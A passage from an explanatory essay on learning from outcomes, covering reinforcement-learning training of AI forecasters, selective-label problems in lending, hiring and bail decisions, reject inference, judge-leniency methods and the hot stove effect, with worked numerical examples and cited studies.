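| 70% | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.29 |
| 60% | −0.04 | +0.32 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 40% | −0.44 | +0.72 | −0.09 | −0.73 |

The 70 per cent forecast earns the most reward over many questions, but on any one question the largest reward goes to either the 90 per cent forecast or the 40 per cent one. The training therefore works only if the model sees enough similar cases. The four forecasts also have to differ, as answers do in training on maths, or the model learns nothing from the outcome.

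The last column shows why Turtel and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation that is common when training on maths. The four scores are further apart when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for a confident miss, and the 90 per cent forecast scores best. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had already shown the same effect in an experiment in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. A model trained with the division put 39.3 per cent of its forecasts below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent for a model trained without it. The first model gave a probability of exactly zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Both models were trained on the same outcomes, so prompt and accurate feedback can still produce a bias if the developer turns it into rewards badly.

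In the 2026 study, the researchers tested the trained model on 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The model's Brier score fell from 0.247 before training to 0.179 after it. Its calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities it gave and how often the events happened, fell from 0.218 to 0.104. Qwen3-235B, a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters but without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211 and a calibration error of 0.19.

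The researchers also took the median of seven forecasts from the untrained 32-billion-parameter model. This lowered its Brier score only to 0.239, and its calibration error rose slightly, to 0.229. Such a result would be expected if much of the error was bias, since repeated forecasts from the same model share it.

### Tests by other researchers

Four employees of Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the method, wrote the 2026 study, so independent evidence is important. The best I know of is *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Georgia Tech and Amazon. They trained a different model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The model searched for its own evidence and made forecasts on several dates before each event, so one outcome could be used to score several forecasts.

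The model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 later events, and from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX, a separate benchmark. These scores are higher than those of Turtel and colleagues because many of the questions had more than two possible answers, and the score adds up the errors on every answer. The results support the same conclusion with a different model and different questions, though the experiment was not a direct replication.

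Ye and colleagues then gave the original and trained models identical sets of articles to find out whether training had improved the search for evidence or the use of it. The trained model scored about 0.06 better. Replacing the articles the original model had found with those the trained model had found improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model also scored 0.035 better with no articles, so part of what it learned was probably a better default level of confidence.

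Ye and colleagues had less success with OpenForecaster, an earlier method that also trains on outcomes. It improved the FutureX score to 0.583 but worsened the other score to 0.765, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped with the original model's. They think this is partly because the trained model looked up less evidence. OpenForecaster's training supplied articles in advance, so the model could not learn from the outcomes what to look up.

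### How AI forecasters compare with people

AI forecasters are now close to skilled people on questions that resolve within a few months. Metaculus runs contests between a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the people did better. Metaculus reported a score of −20.03 for the bots in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of only 0.26 points that summer, far too small to show that the professionals were better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

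In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. But the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best forecasters. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winning bot's developer spent less than 150 hours on it.

Another comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated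 their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

Its other objection is that the systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for questions taken from prediction markets, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that beat the price after correcting for the number of tests. A system that copies an accurate price can match a superforecaster without having learned much from outcomes itself.

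These results are also weak evidence that outcome training caused the improvement, because much of the improvement came from larger general-purpose models. Many of the best bots combine several of these models with a good news search. The bots' developers still learn from outcomes by rerunning the bots on old questions with different instructions and keeping the instructions that work.

### Where past events run out

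Training on past events is only useful if the model doesn't already know what happened. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the outcome can leak to the model. The articles given to the model may contain later information, for instance because a website has the wrong publication date, or the model may have read about the outcome in its original training. Turtel and colleagues (2025) used each question only once, in date order, because a model that saw the questions again after learning the outcomes overfitted badly. Ye and colleagues guarded against the second kind of leak by training only on events that happened after GLM-4.5-Air's public release.

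This precaution limits how far ahead a model can learn to forecast. If its original training data ends in January and the developer trains it on forecasts in December, the longest forecasts with known outcomes cover about eleven months. Practising ten-year forecasts would require a model whose original training data ends at least ten years ago. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) describes something similar, an AI with no knowledge of modern events, as the ideal way to test long-term forecasting. Otherwise the developer has to wait for the outcome or train on some early sign of it. When Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* appeared, only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons.

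Long-term questions also provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests, because one recession or war can affect hundreds of them. If the errors on *n* questions all have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, their average is only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent questions. With 1,000 questions and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten. The same difficulty makes it hard to interpret forecasters' record on AI itself. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts think this is a flaw in the usual methods, while others think it may be a single mistake that showed up in many related questions. A few more years of outcomes may not settle it.

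Luck can hide reasoning errors even over short horizons. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts by AI systems to answer 30 Polymarket questions. Attempts with reasoning errors, such as overstated evidence, picked the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. They therefore trained a model on the grades another model gave its research and reasoning, without using the outcomes. On 229 resolved ForecastBench questions, the trained model's Brier score improved from 0.192 to 0.151 with one training algorithm, but only to 0.176 with another.

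Outcome feedback during training therefore isn't always necessary if someone already knows what good forecasting looks like. But the researchers still needed resolved questions to test whether their marking scheme had worked.

### Outcomes that never arrive

Suppose a government asks a model how a tax cut would affect unemployment. The model forecasts 5 per cent with the cut and 6 per cent without it. The government cuts the tax, and a year later unemployment is 5 per cent. The first forecast was right, but the model's estimate of the cut's effect also depends on the second, and no one can observe what unemployment would have been without the cut. If it would have been 5 per cent anyway, the cut had no effect. A model could overestimate the effect of every tax cut in this way and still get a perfect score on the forecasts that resolve.

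A developer could score only the forecasts whose conditions came true, and collect many cases of governments that did and didn't cut taxes. But governments often cut taxes because the economy is already weak, so the two groups' economies would differ for reasons other than the tax cuts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a party that wins an election because of a bad economy. A forecast that the economy will be bad if that party wins may well come true, even if the party does no harm. This scoring would reward the model for predicting what usually follows a policy, which may differ from what the policy causes.

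One suggestion is to have the model make separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances, changing only the policy between them. One company, and perhaps others, is already trying a similar method, although nobody has studied its accuracy. But the forecasts for the policy not chosen still have no outcomes to score them against.

The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to get round this. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it as often as they like, so they can observe both outcomes and measure the decision's effect directly. This should show how much worse models are at forecasting the effects of a decision than at ordinary forecasting. Anyone applying the result to tax policy must assume that the gap is similar outside the game.

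## Outcomes hidden by the decision itself in hiring, lending and bail

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, an employer finds out how well people work only if it hires them, and a court finds out whether defendants will return for trial only if a judge releases them. Records of these decisions have selective labels, because the decision determines which cases get an outcome, or label. A lender that turns someone down may see no outcome at all, whereas a government that cuts taxes at least sees the economy afterwards, even though it can't observe what would have happened without the cut.

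Let *Y*\* be what would happen if the answer were yes. In lending, it is 1 if the applicant would default and 0 if they would repay. Let *Z* be the decision, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, write the recorded outcome as

*Y* = *Z* × *Y*\*

For a rejected applicant *Z* is 0, so *Y* is 0 whether or not they would have defaulted. That 0 says nothing about the applicant, and the lender must keep it apart from the 0 of a repaid loan. If the lender accepts a share *a* of applicants, a model's error rate over all of them is

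*a* × (error rate among the accepted) + (1 − *a*) × (error rate among the rejected)

The lender's records show only the error rate among accepted applicants. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on such records estimates outcomes for people someone has already chosen, but the lender then applies it to every applicant.

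### A lender whose model looks accurate

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and each has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting. The lender's model estimates this correctly for 300 of them but gives the other 700 a 40 per cent chance, perhaps because they are self-employed. The lender approves the 300 and rejects the 700.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 700 |
| Default rate the model predicts | 10% | 40% |
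| True default rate | 10% | 10% |
| Would default | 30 | 70 |
| Would repay | 270 | 630 |
| Outcomes the lender records | 300 | 0 |
| Average Brier score | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Thirty of the 300 borrowers default, as the model predicted. The lender calculates a Brier score of 0.09 for them, the best possible average for people with a 10 per cent chance of default. The score over all 1,000 applicants would be 0.153, but nobody can calculate it because there are no repayment records for the 630 rejected applicants who would have repaid.

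With ten times as many applicants, the lender would approve 3,000 people and see about 300 defaults. It would be more certain of the 10 per cent default rate among its borrowers, but it would have turned away 6,300 good customers instead of 630. Faster outcomes wouldn't help either. Even if the lender learned the outcome of every loan overnight, it would have outcomes only for the original 300 borrowers and none for the 700 applicants it rejected.

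*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) states that as the number of records grows, the measured error approaches the error among accepted cases, which may differ from the error among all cases. The lender in the example can tell from its records only that between 30 and 730 of the 1,000 applicants would default. That range, from 3 to 73 per cent, would be just as wide with a million applicants.

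The records may not even show which of two models is better. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which a quarter of the outcomes are known, half of them 1 and half 0. One model always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1, so each is wrong on half the known cases. If all the hidden outcomes are 0, the model that always predicts 0 is wrong in 12.5 per cent of all cases and the other in 87.5 per cent. If they are all 1, the error rates are reversed.

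The lender would soon notice the opposite mistake. If the model had predicted a 10 per cent default rate for 700 people whose true rate was 40 per cent, the lender would have approved them and about 280 would have defaulted. The lender can therefore learn from its records where the model is too generous, but not where it is too strict. Retraining on the accepted cases can make the problem worse. In an example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the decision-maker sees only one type of applicant, and all of them succeed. More extreme models fit those records better, so retraining picks the most extreme one available.

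### What is missing in each setting

A loan can default at any time until the last payment, so a lender may wait years for the outcomes of the loans it makes, and it never gets an outcome for a loan it refused. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) notes that outcomes are also missing for applicants who were approved but turned down the terms. Lenders and researchers sometimes use a substitute, such as whether a rejected applicant defaulted on credit from another lender. But a missed credit card payment is a different event from a mortgage default, and people whom every lender refuses have no such record.

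Even for the people they hire, employers have no clear equivalent of a missed payment. They usually record a manager's opinion instead. *Artificial or intelligent?*, an article on using machine learning to select doctors, describes the lack of agreement on what makes a good doctor and says that earlier research often relied on supervisors' ratings. If the screener marks down people with career breaks and a manager also thinks poorly of them, the few the firm hires may get poor ratings, which will make the screener look right. The rejected applicants probably have jobs elsewhere, so some record of their work may exist, but it is in another firm's files and may be about a different job.

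In bail cases, the outcome isn't known until the trial. A defendant held in jail can't miss a court date or commit a burglary, so even at trial the court doesn't know what they would have done if released. For defendants who were released, the court can reliably record whether they appeared, but it has no equally reliable record of whether they committed a crime, so it uses rearrest instead. Rearrest leaves out crimes that the police never solve and includes arrests of innocent people. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents can appear more dangerous than other people who behave the same way. These errors affect many people, since *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that over 60 per cent of Americans live in places that use risk assessment tools.

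Some rejected options still produce outcomes that can be observed. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) describes an automated system for trading cryptocurrency tokens. When the system rejects a token, the token still has a market price, so the operator can track it and find out whether the decision was right. An employer can't observe how a rejected applicant would have performed in the job.

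### Information that only the decider had

Statisticians have a standard correction for records that contain too few of some kinds of people. They estimate the chance that a judge releases a defendant with a given file, and weight each released defendant by 1 divided by that chance. If judges release a quarter of the defendants with two previous arrests, each of those released counts as four people.

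This works if the file contains everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, but in court the judge sees that 50 of them have brought a relative who promises to get them to trial. The judge releases those 50, and five fail to appear. The correction counts each released defendant twice, so the corrected estimate is 10 failures per 100 defendants. But if 20 of the 50 without a relative would have failed to appear, the true rate is 25 per cent.

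Now suppose the judge chose by something irrelevant, such as the defendants' clothes, and only five of the other 50 would have failed to appear. The estimate of 10 per cent is then correct. The files and recorded outcomes are the same in both cases, so the researcher cannot tell from them whether the estimate is correct. More data of the same kind would not help, because with 100,000 defendants the researcher would still estimate 10 per cent in both cases, only very precisely.

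De-Arteaga and colleagues show that reweighting can fail even when the file is complete. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. If judges release none of them, there are no released murder defendants to give more weight, and their risk can only be estimated from the outcomes of other kinds of defendants.

Their remedy is to trust the experts in cases where they nearly always agree. They tested it on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years, which the researchers could see only for investigated reports. They trained one model to predict the staff's decisions. When it predicted less than a 5 per cent chance of an investigation, they assumed that no placement would have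 followed and added the case to the training data.

On the real data, this made no difference to overall performance, probably because few reports were so clear-cut. A partly simulated version was set up so that the staff were right about the reports they dismissed. There, a model trained only on investigated reports did badly on the rest, and testing it on investigated reports would not have exposed the problem. The method assumes that agreement among experts is a sign that they are correct, but De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may also agree because they share a bias.

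### Reject inference

For decades, lenders have tried to fill in the missing outcomes using a technique called reject inference. In a simple version, the lender uses the loans it made to predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid, adds those predictions to its records as if they were real outcomes, and fits a new model to the combined data.

In the lending example, the lender could assume that the 700 rejected applicants would default at the same 10 per cent rate as its borrowers. That would be correct here, but the lender would use the same figure if the rejected applicants' true rate were 40 per cent. Alternatively, it could use its model's prediction and add 280 imaginary defaults to the training data, but a new model trained on that data would learn the old model's mistake. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* cites a 2004 study by Crook and Banasik, who tested the usual assumption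 about rejected applicants and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit. The bank accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers (4.2 per cent) defaulted. The default rate for all the applicants could be anywhere from 1.7 to 60.8 per cent, depending on how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. It is probably above 4.2 per cent, because the bank turned down the people it thought most likely to default. A 2013 study had used reject inference on the same records. The new paper, whose author also worked on that study, concludes that the data can't determine how large the correction should be.

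The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that when a lender repeatedly retrains its model, reject inference can raise accuracy while recall falls sharply. Recall is the share of target cases, such as defaults, that a model identifies. If 5 per cent of borrowers default, a model that predicts no defaults is 95 per cent accurate but has a recall of zero.

People still mistake a model's predictions about rejected applicants for evidence of how those applicants would have repaid. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit score for small Malaysian businesses. Its developers built the score from approved applicants and then applied it to 264 rejected ones. It rated 256 as high risk and none as low risk, and the developers concluded that the rejections were "not arbitrary". The result shows that the rejected businesses had bank statements the score treats as risky, but not that any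 of them would have defaulted, since none had received the loan.

### Using lenient and strict judges

Human decision-makers differ, so some outcomes that one would have hidden can be seen in another's cases. One judge might jail a defendant whom another would release. If the court assigns cases more or less at random, each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, so researchers can use lenient judges' cases to learn about some of the people strict judges jail.

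One method is contraction, which Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues set out in a 2017 paper, *The Selective Labels Problem*. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 140 fail to appear. To test an algorithm, a researcher has it pick the 100 defendants with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are all known. If 60 of those 100 failed to appear, jailing all 100 would have left 800 defendants free and 120 failures. The strict judge also released 800 but had 140 failures, so the algorithm chose better.

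The researcher never has to guess an outcome, because the algorithm only removes people from the released group. For the same reason, contraction can't test whether the algorithm should release anyone the lenient judge jailed. The result also depends partly on the lenient judge, who may have chosen the first 100 people to jail using information from the courtroom that an algorithm working alone wouldn't have.

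Economists use the same differences in another way, treating the judge as an instrument. An instrument is something that changes the decision but has no other connection to the outcome. Chen and colleagues give the conditions: judges must differ in how they decide, their assignment must be unrelated to the defendants' hidden characteristics, and the judge's identity must not affect the recorded outcome except through the decision. The basic calculation compares the two judges:

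(18% − 14%) / (90% − 80%) = 40%

The numerator is the difference in failures as a share of all cases, and the denominator is the difference in release rates. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, 40 per cent is the failure rate among the extra people the lenient judge releases. This condition may not hold, because two judges may worry about different things. Rambachan and colleagues think it is particularly unlikely to hold for randomly assigned decision-makers.

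Chen and colleagues ask when a ratio of this kind gives the risk for all defendants with the same file, including those every judge jails. It does so only if the hidden characteristics that make judges disagree are unrelated to risk. That can't be true in the example, because a rate of 40 per cent would mean 400 failures in 1,000 cases. The lenient judge saw 180 failures and jailed 100 people, so even if all 100 would have failed, the total would be only 280.

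Estimating a range requires fewer assumptions than estimating a single rate. The lenient judge's cases put the true rate between 18 and 28 per cent, and the strict judge's put it between 14 and 34. Since both judges had similar defendants, the rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 18 and 28 per cent. A judge who released 95 per cent of defendants would narrow the range to five points at most. Chen and colleagues derive such ranges for cases with more than two possible outcomes, then train a model to minimise its worst possible error within the range.

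Researchers who want a single figure can extend the trend. Failures rose by four points when releases rose by ten, so a judge who released everyone might see 22 per cent fail. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used judges' different release rates to estimate the average risk of Black and white defendants in New York City, including those whom judges had jailed. This let them compare release rates for defendants of equal risk. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), they adapted the approach to test algorithms. The estimates are only as accurate as the extended trend. In the example, if the last 100 defendants are much riskier than the previous 100, the true figure will be above 22 per cent.

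### The 2018 bail study

In the best-known application of these ideas, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on past bail cases to predict what defendants would do if released. They then simulated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided who went to jail. They handled the missing outcomes in several ways, including by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges.

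In one simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without changing the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. If the figures are right, judges had been making harmful mistakes for years while the courts were learning the outcomes of thousands of cases.

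Some of the simulated gains are less certain than others. Researchers can use contraction to check what happens when an algorithm jails more people than a lenient judge did. But estimating the effects of releasing people whom even the most lenient judges jailed requires an assumption about outcomes that nobody saw. Rambachan and colleagues add that contraction gives one figure from a range that the data allow, so it can make the result look more certain than it is.

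Another objection is that judges may not have been trying to do what the algorithm did. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant might care more about violence than about missed court dates, or might know something that isn't in the file. Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated this, so they checked violent crime and racial disparities separately. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) re-examined their New York data using a more general test, developed by Ashesh Rambachan, of whether a judge's decisions are consistent with accurate predictions, given the judge's own preferences and some private information. Courthouse News reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This supports the main conclusion of the 2018 study for some judges but doesn't show whether the others made mistakes too.

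The simulations also had the algorithm make the decisions, while in practice judges usually get its advice and decide for themselves. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges may worry less about being blamed for a mistake when an algorithm has recommended the decision. Adopting an algorithm can therefore change judges' behaviour in ways that a simulation based on predictions alone leaves out.

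### Stating how wrong the hidden outcomes could be

More recently, researchers have tended to calculate how different the hidden cases would have to be to change the conclusion, rather than seek a single answer. Rambachan and colleagues did this with personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. If they ignored hidden differences between borrowers and other applicants, the bank's credit score seemed more accurate for people with higher incomes. They then calculated how large those differences would have to be for the gap in accuracy between income groups to disappear. The bank's staff can judge whether differences that large are plausible, even though the data can't show whether they exist.

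Mansouri limits how far the odds of default can differ between approved and rejected applicants with the same file. Suppose loan officers approve 300 of 1,000 applicants with identical files, and 10 per cent of the 300 default. Their odds of default are 1 to 9. If the odds among the rejected can be at most twice as high or half as high, between 5.3 and 18.2 per cent of them would have defaulted. The rate for all 1,000 is then between 6.7 and 15.7 per cent. Without the limit, it could be anywhere between 3 and 73 per cent. Anyone who believes that 40 per cent of the rejected applicants would have defaulted must also believe that their odds were six times as high as those of borrowers with the same file. The calculation makes that belief explicit, but the limit still has to be chosen using information from outside the records.

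Sometimes the missing outcome exists and an organisation can pay to find it. A hospital may not know what happened to patients who went elsewhere for later treatment, but it can match its files with other hospitals'. Mansouri gives a rule for choosing which outcomes to look up first, based on how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost. In tests on loans whose repayment was known but temporarily concealed, looking up about 16 per cent of the concealed outcomes removed a median of 61 per cent of the uncertainty about large errors. Looking up the same number at random removed 16 per cent. The rule can't help with loans that were never made, because they have no repayment outcome to look up.

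Liu, Molinari and Velez show that a firm can sometimes improve a model without knowing the hidden outcomes. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, the recorded data may be enough to show that the current algorithm is not the best available. In that case, they can construct another that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They have not yet published an application to real data. They also warn that a firm that measures accuracy only on the people its earlier decisions selected could misreport it under the EU's AI Act, which requires appropriate accuracy from high-risk systems.

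*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary by D'Amour (2025), describes work by Ben-Michael and colleagues with a similar purpose. Like the bail studies, their work uses records of human decisions. It provides more rigorous ways to evaluate an AI system that might change those decisions, and demonstrates them in criminal justice.

### When many employers use one screener

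Many of these methods get weaker if one AI system makes the decisions that many people used to make. Suppose ten employers each have a 70 per cent chance of rejecting a particular good applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so at least one will almost certainly hire the applicant and find out that the rejections were wrong. If all ten use the same screener with the same cut-off, the chance that they all reject the applicant is 70 per cent.

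When ten employers use the same screener, contraction has no lenient employer to start from. The instrument calculation also fails, because it divides by the difference in acceptance rates, which is zero. The approach of De-Arteaga and colleagues becomes misleading, because copies of one screener always agree and their agreement is not evidence that they are right. An analyst who saw all ten employers reject the same applicant might reasonably mistake this for a consensus.

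A screener removes one difficulty that judges create, because its operator can store everything it used, whereas a judge may respond to something unrecorded, such as a relative in the courtroom. If the screener makes the final decision alone, the file then contains all the information behind the decision, and unrecorded information no longer makes reweighting unreliable. But a screener that always gives the same score to the same file rejects everyone below its cut-off. There are then no accepted applicants with the same details to count more heavily, so the employer has to extrapolate from people just above the cut-off to people well below it.

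Some variation may survive because employers may set different cut-offs. One that interviews the top 20 per cent will learn about people whom another, interviewing the top 5 per cent, turned away. If the two attract similar applicants, contraction could work again for the group between the cut-offs. Recruiters may also overrule the screener, and a language model may give the same application slightly different scores on different days, which would let a few borderline applicants through by chance. But unless an employer hires some of the applicants whom the screener always puts near the bottom as an experiment, neither the employers nor the developer will learn how those applicants would have done.

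## Why options wrongly avoided stay avoided

Unlike a bank studying a fixed set of old loan records, most learners keep making choices, and each result affects which results they see next. A diner who has a bad meal at a good restaurant may never go back and learn that the chef was ill. If a bad restaurant happens to serve the diner a good meal, the diner will go back, and the next few meals will correct the mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, hot or cold.

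### The smallest case

Suppose an option's payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it once. If the result is positive, the learner tries it once more and averages the two results. If the result is negative, the learner stops and keeps that result as the final estimate.

| First result | Share of learners | Average after first try | Average final estimate | Contribution to overall average |
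|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50% | +0.80 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Negative | 50% | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.40 |

The second result averages 0, so it brings the lucky learners' estimates down by half, from 0.80 to 0.40. The unlucky learners have no second result to bring theirs up. The average final estimate is therefore

−0.40 + 0.20 = −0.20

Each result is unbiased and the learners only take averages, but their estimates are biased because a bad first result counts in full while a good one counts for half. About 62 per cent of learners end up with an estimate below 0. The average estimate would still be −0.20 with a million learners, and getting the results sooner wouldn't change it.

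The same rule makes learners give up good options. If an option's true average is +0.5, 31 per cent of learners get a negative first result and never try it again. If the true average is −0.5, 31 per cent get a positive first result and try again. If they continue only while the average of their results is positive, they all eventually stop, because their losses bring that average below zero.

### Options tried less often

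People don't always drop an option they dislike. A firm that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another when too many of its first choices turn it down. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias remains in such cases. Suppose the learner tries an option *k* times, then *h* more times if the average so far is positive and *l* more times if it is negative. If the true average is 0 and *σ* is the standard deviation of a single result, the average final estimate is

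−*σ*√*k* (*h* − *l*) / [√(2π) (*k* + *l*)(*k* + *h*)]

Setting *k*, *h* and *σ* to 1 and *l* to 0 gives the −0.20 above. In Denrell's example, the learner starts with two tries and then makes ten more after a good start or one more after a bad one. The average estimate is −0.14, and 59 per cent of learners end up with an estimate below 0. If the results are five times as noisy, the average falls to −0.71. The bias disappears when *h* equals *l*, because the first results then have no effect on how many more results the learner sees.

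More tries also reduce the bias. In Denrell's example, making ten times as many tries at every stage raises the average estimate from −0.14 to about −0.04. An option can therefore slowly recover its reputation only if it still gets some use.

Bayesian learners are more sophisticated and give less weight to small samples. They start with a belief about how good such options usually are and update it by the rules of probability. Denrell proves that their beliefs are right on average, yet most of them still end up too pessimistic. In his simulations, half of the options had true averages below 0, but 53 per cent of the learners believed theirs did, rising to 58 per cent when the results were noisier. The pessimists' estimates stay fairly close to 0 because they rest on few results. The optimists are fewer, but their estimates are further from 0, so the two groups balance.

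### Why a rational learner may accept the bias

Trying an option again after a bad result can lead to a further loss, and the learner may not expect to use the option often enough to make up for it. Suppose the true averages of different options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, each result varies around its option's true average by the same amount, and avoiding the option yields 0. After a first result of −1, the best estimate of the option's average is −0.5, so the learner should expect to lose 0.5 by trying it again. The second result might persuade the learner to keep using the option. If the learner then decides for good, that possibility adds about 0.02 to the expected result of each later occasion. This gain outweighs the expected loss only if the learner would have at least 23 later occasions to use the option.

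A tourist can reasonably avoid a restaurant after one bad meal, because they will have few later chances to use what a second visit would teach them. An AI adviser with a million users will have many more, so it makes sense for it to try the option again. But one user takes the risk while the others benefit, and few people want to be the patient or buyer who gets the option that looks worse.

Denrell and March also found that the bias shrinks when learning is slower, less precise or more forgetful, which counts against the claim that fast feedback corrects errors. In the example of a good option with a true average of +0.5, a learner who decides after one result drops it 31 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for one who waits for ten results. But waiting also prolongs the use of bad options. Ten tries of an option with a true average of −0.5 lose 5 points on average, instead of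 0.5 for a single try. Fast feedback does no harm if the learner collects ten quick results before deciding, but it makes an early decision more tempting.

### Experiments with people

Psychologists have had more trouble producing the effect in the laboratory than one would expect from the arithmetic. Rich and Gureckis (2015) acknowledge this in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* for the simple version, in which people judge a single unpredictable option. They found a clearer effect when people had to work out which features made an option bad.

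Their 101 participants played beekeepers who met 16 varieties of bee, which differed in legs, body pattern, wings and antennae. The quarter of bees with one combination of two features were dangerous, and the rest were safe. Harvesting honey from a safe hive earned 2 cents, and harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10. One group found out what a hive contained only if they harvested from it. The other group also found out about the hives they avoided. Both groups got feedback immediately.

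In a later test without feedback, the group that had seen every outcome chose correctly 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.5 per cent for the other group. People who saw only the results of their own harvests tended to settle on a single feature. For example, they might avoid all striped bees when only those with double wings were dangerous, and so never learn that the others were safe. Bad luck played no part in the results, since each variety was always safe or always dangerous.

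Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task. A simulated learner developed the bias when it received results only for the hives it chose, but not when it received just as many results for hives picked at random. The bias therefore came from which results were missing. Rich and Gureckis suggest that employers could in the same way learn hiring rules that screen out good applicants. In their own experiment, however, the bias cost participants little, and the group with full information did not earn significantly more on average.

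Evidence from outside the laboratory is more open to other explanations. Denrell's web summary, *Hot Stove Effect*, cites a study of executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks. These executives later borrowed and invested less than others. They may have become too cautious or learned something true about debt.

### Tests on algorithms and language models

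*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that the bias exists for many standard algorithms in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. The average result recorded for a given option tends to be too low, for the same reason as in the smallest case.

An algorithm can also report estimates that are too high. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the bias can be positive if an analyst picks the option that looks best. If a learner tries two equally good options once each, the better result will on average be 0.56 above the truth. An adviser may therefore overrate what it recommends and underrate what it avoids, but it will get new evidence only about what it recommends.

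Recent tests of whether live recommendation systems keep avoiding options they wrongly rejected are hard to find. The closest case is probably online reviews. Denrell points out that buyers avoid badly reviewed products, so those products get few new reviews to offset the old ones.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models more directly in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. They had models fill jobs in a fictional city with applicants from four invented groups. After each of 40 hires, the model learned immediately whether the person had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90 per cent chance of success in every job, but the models didn't know this.

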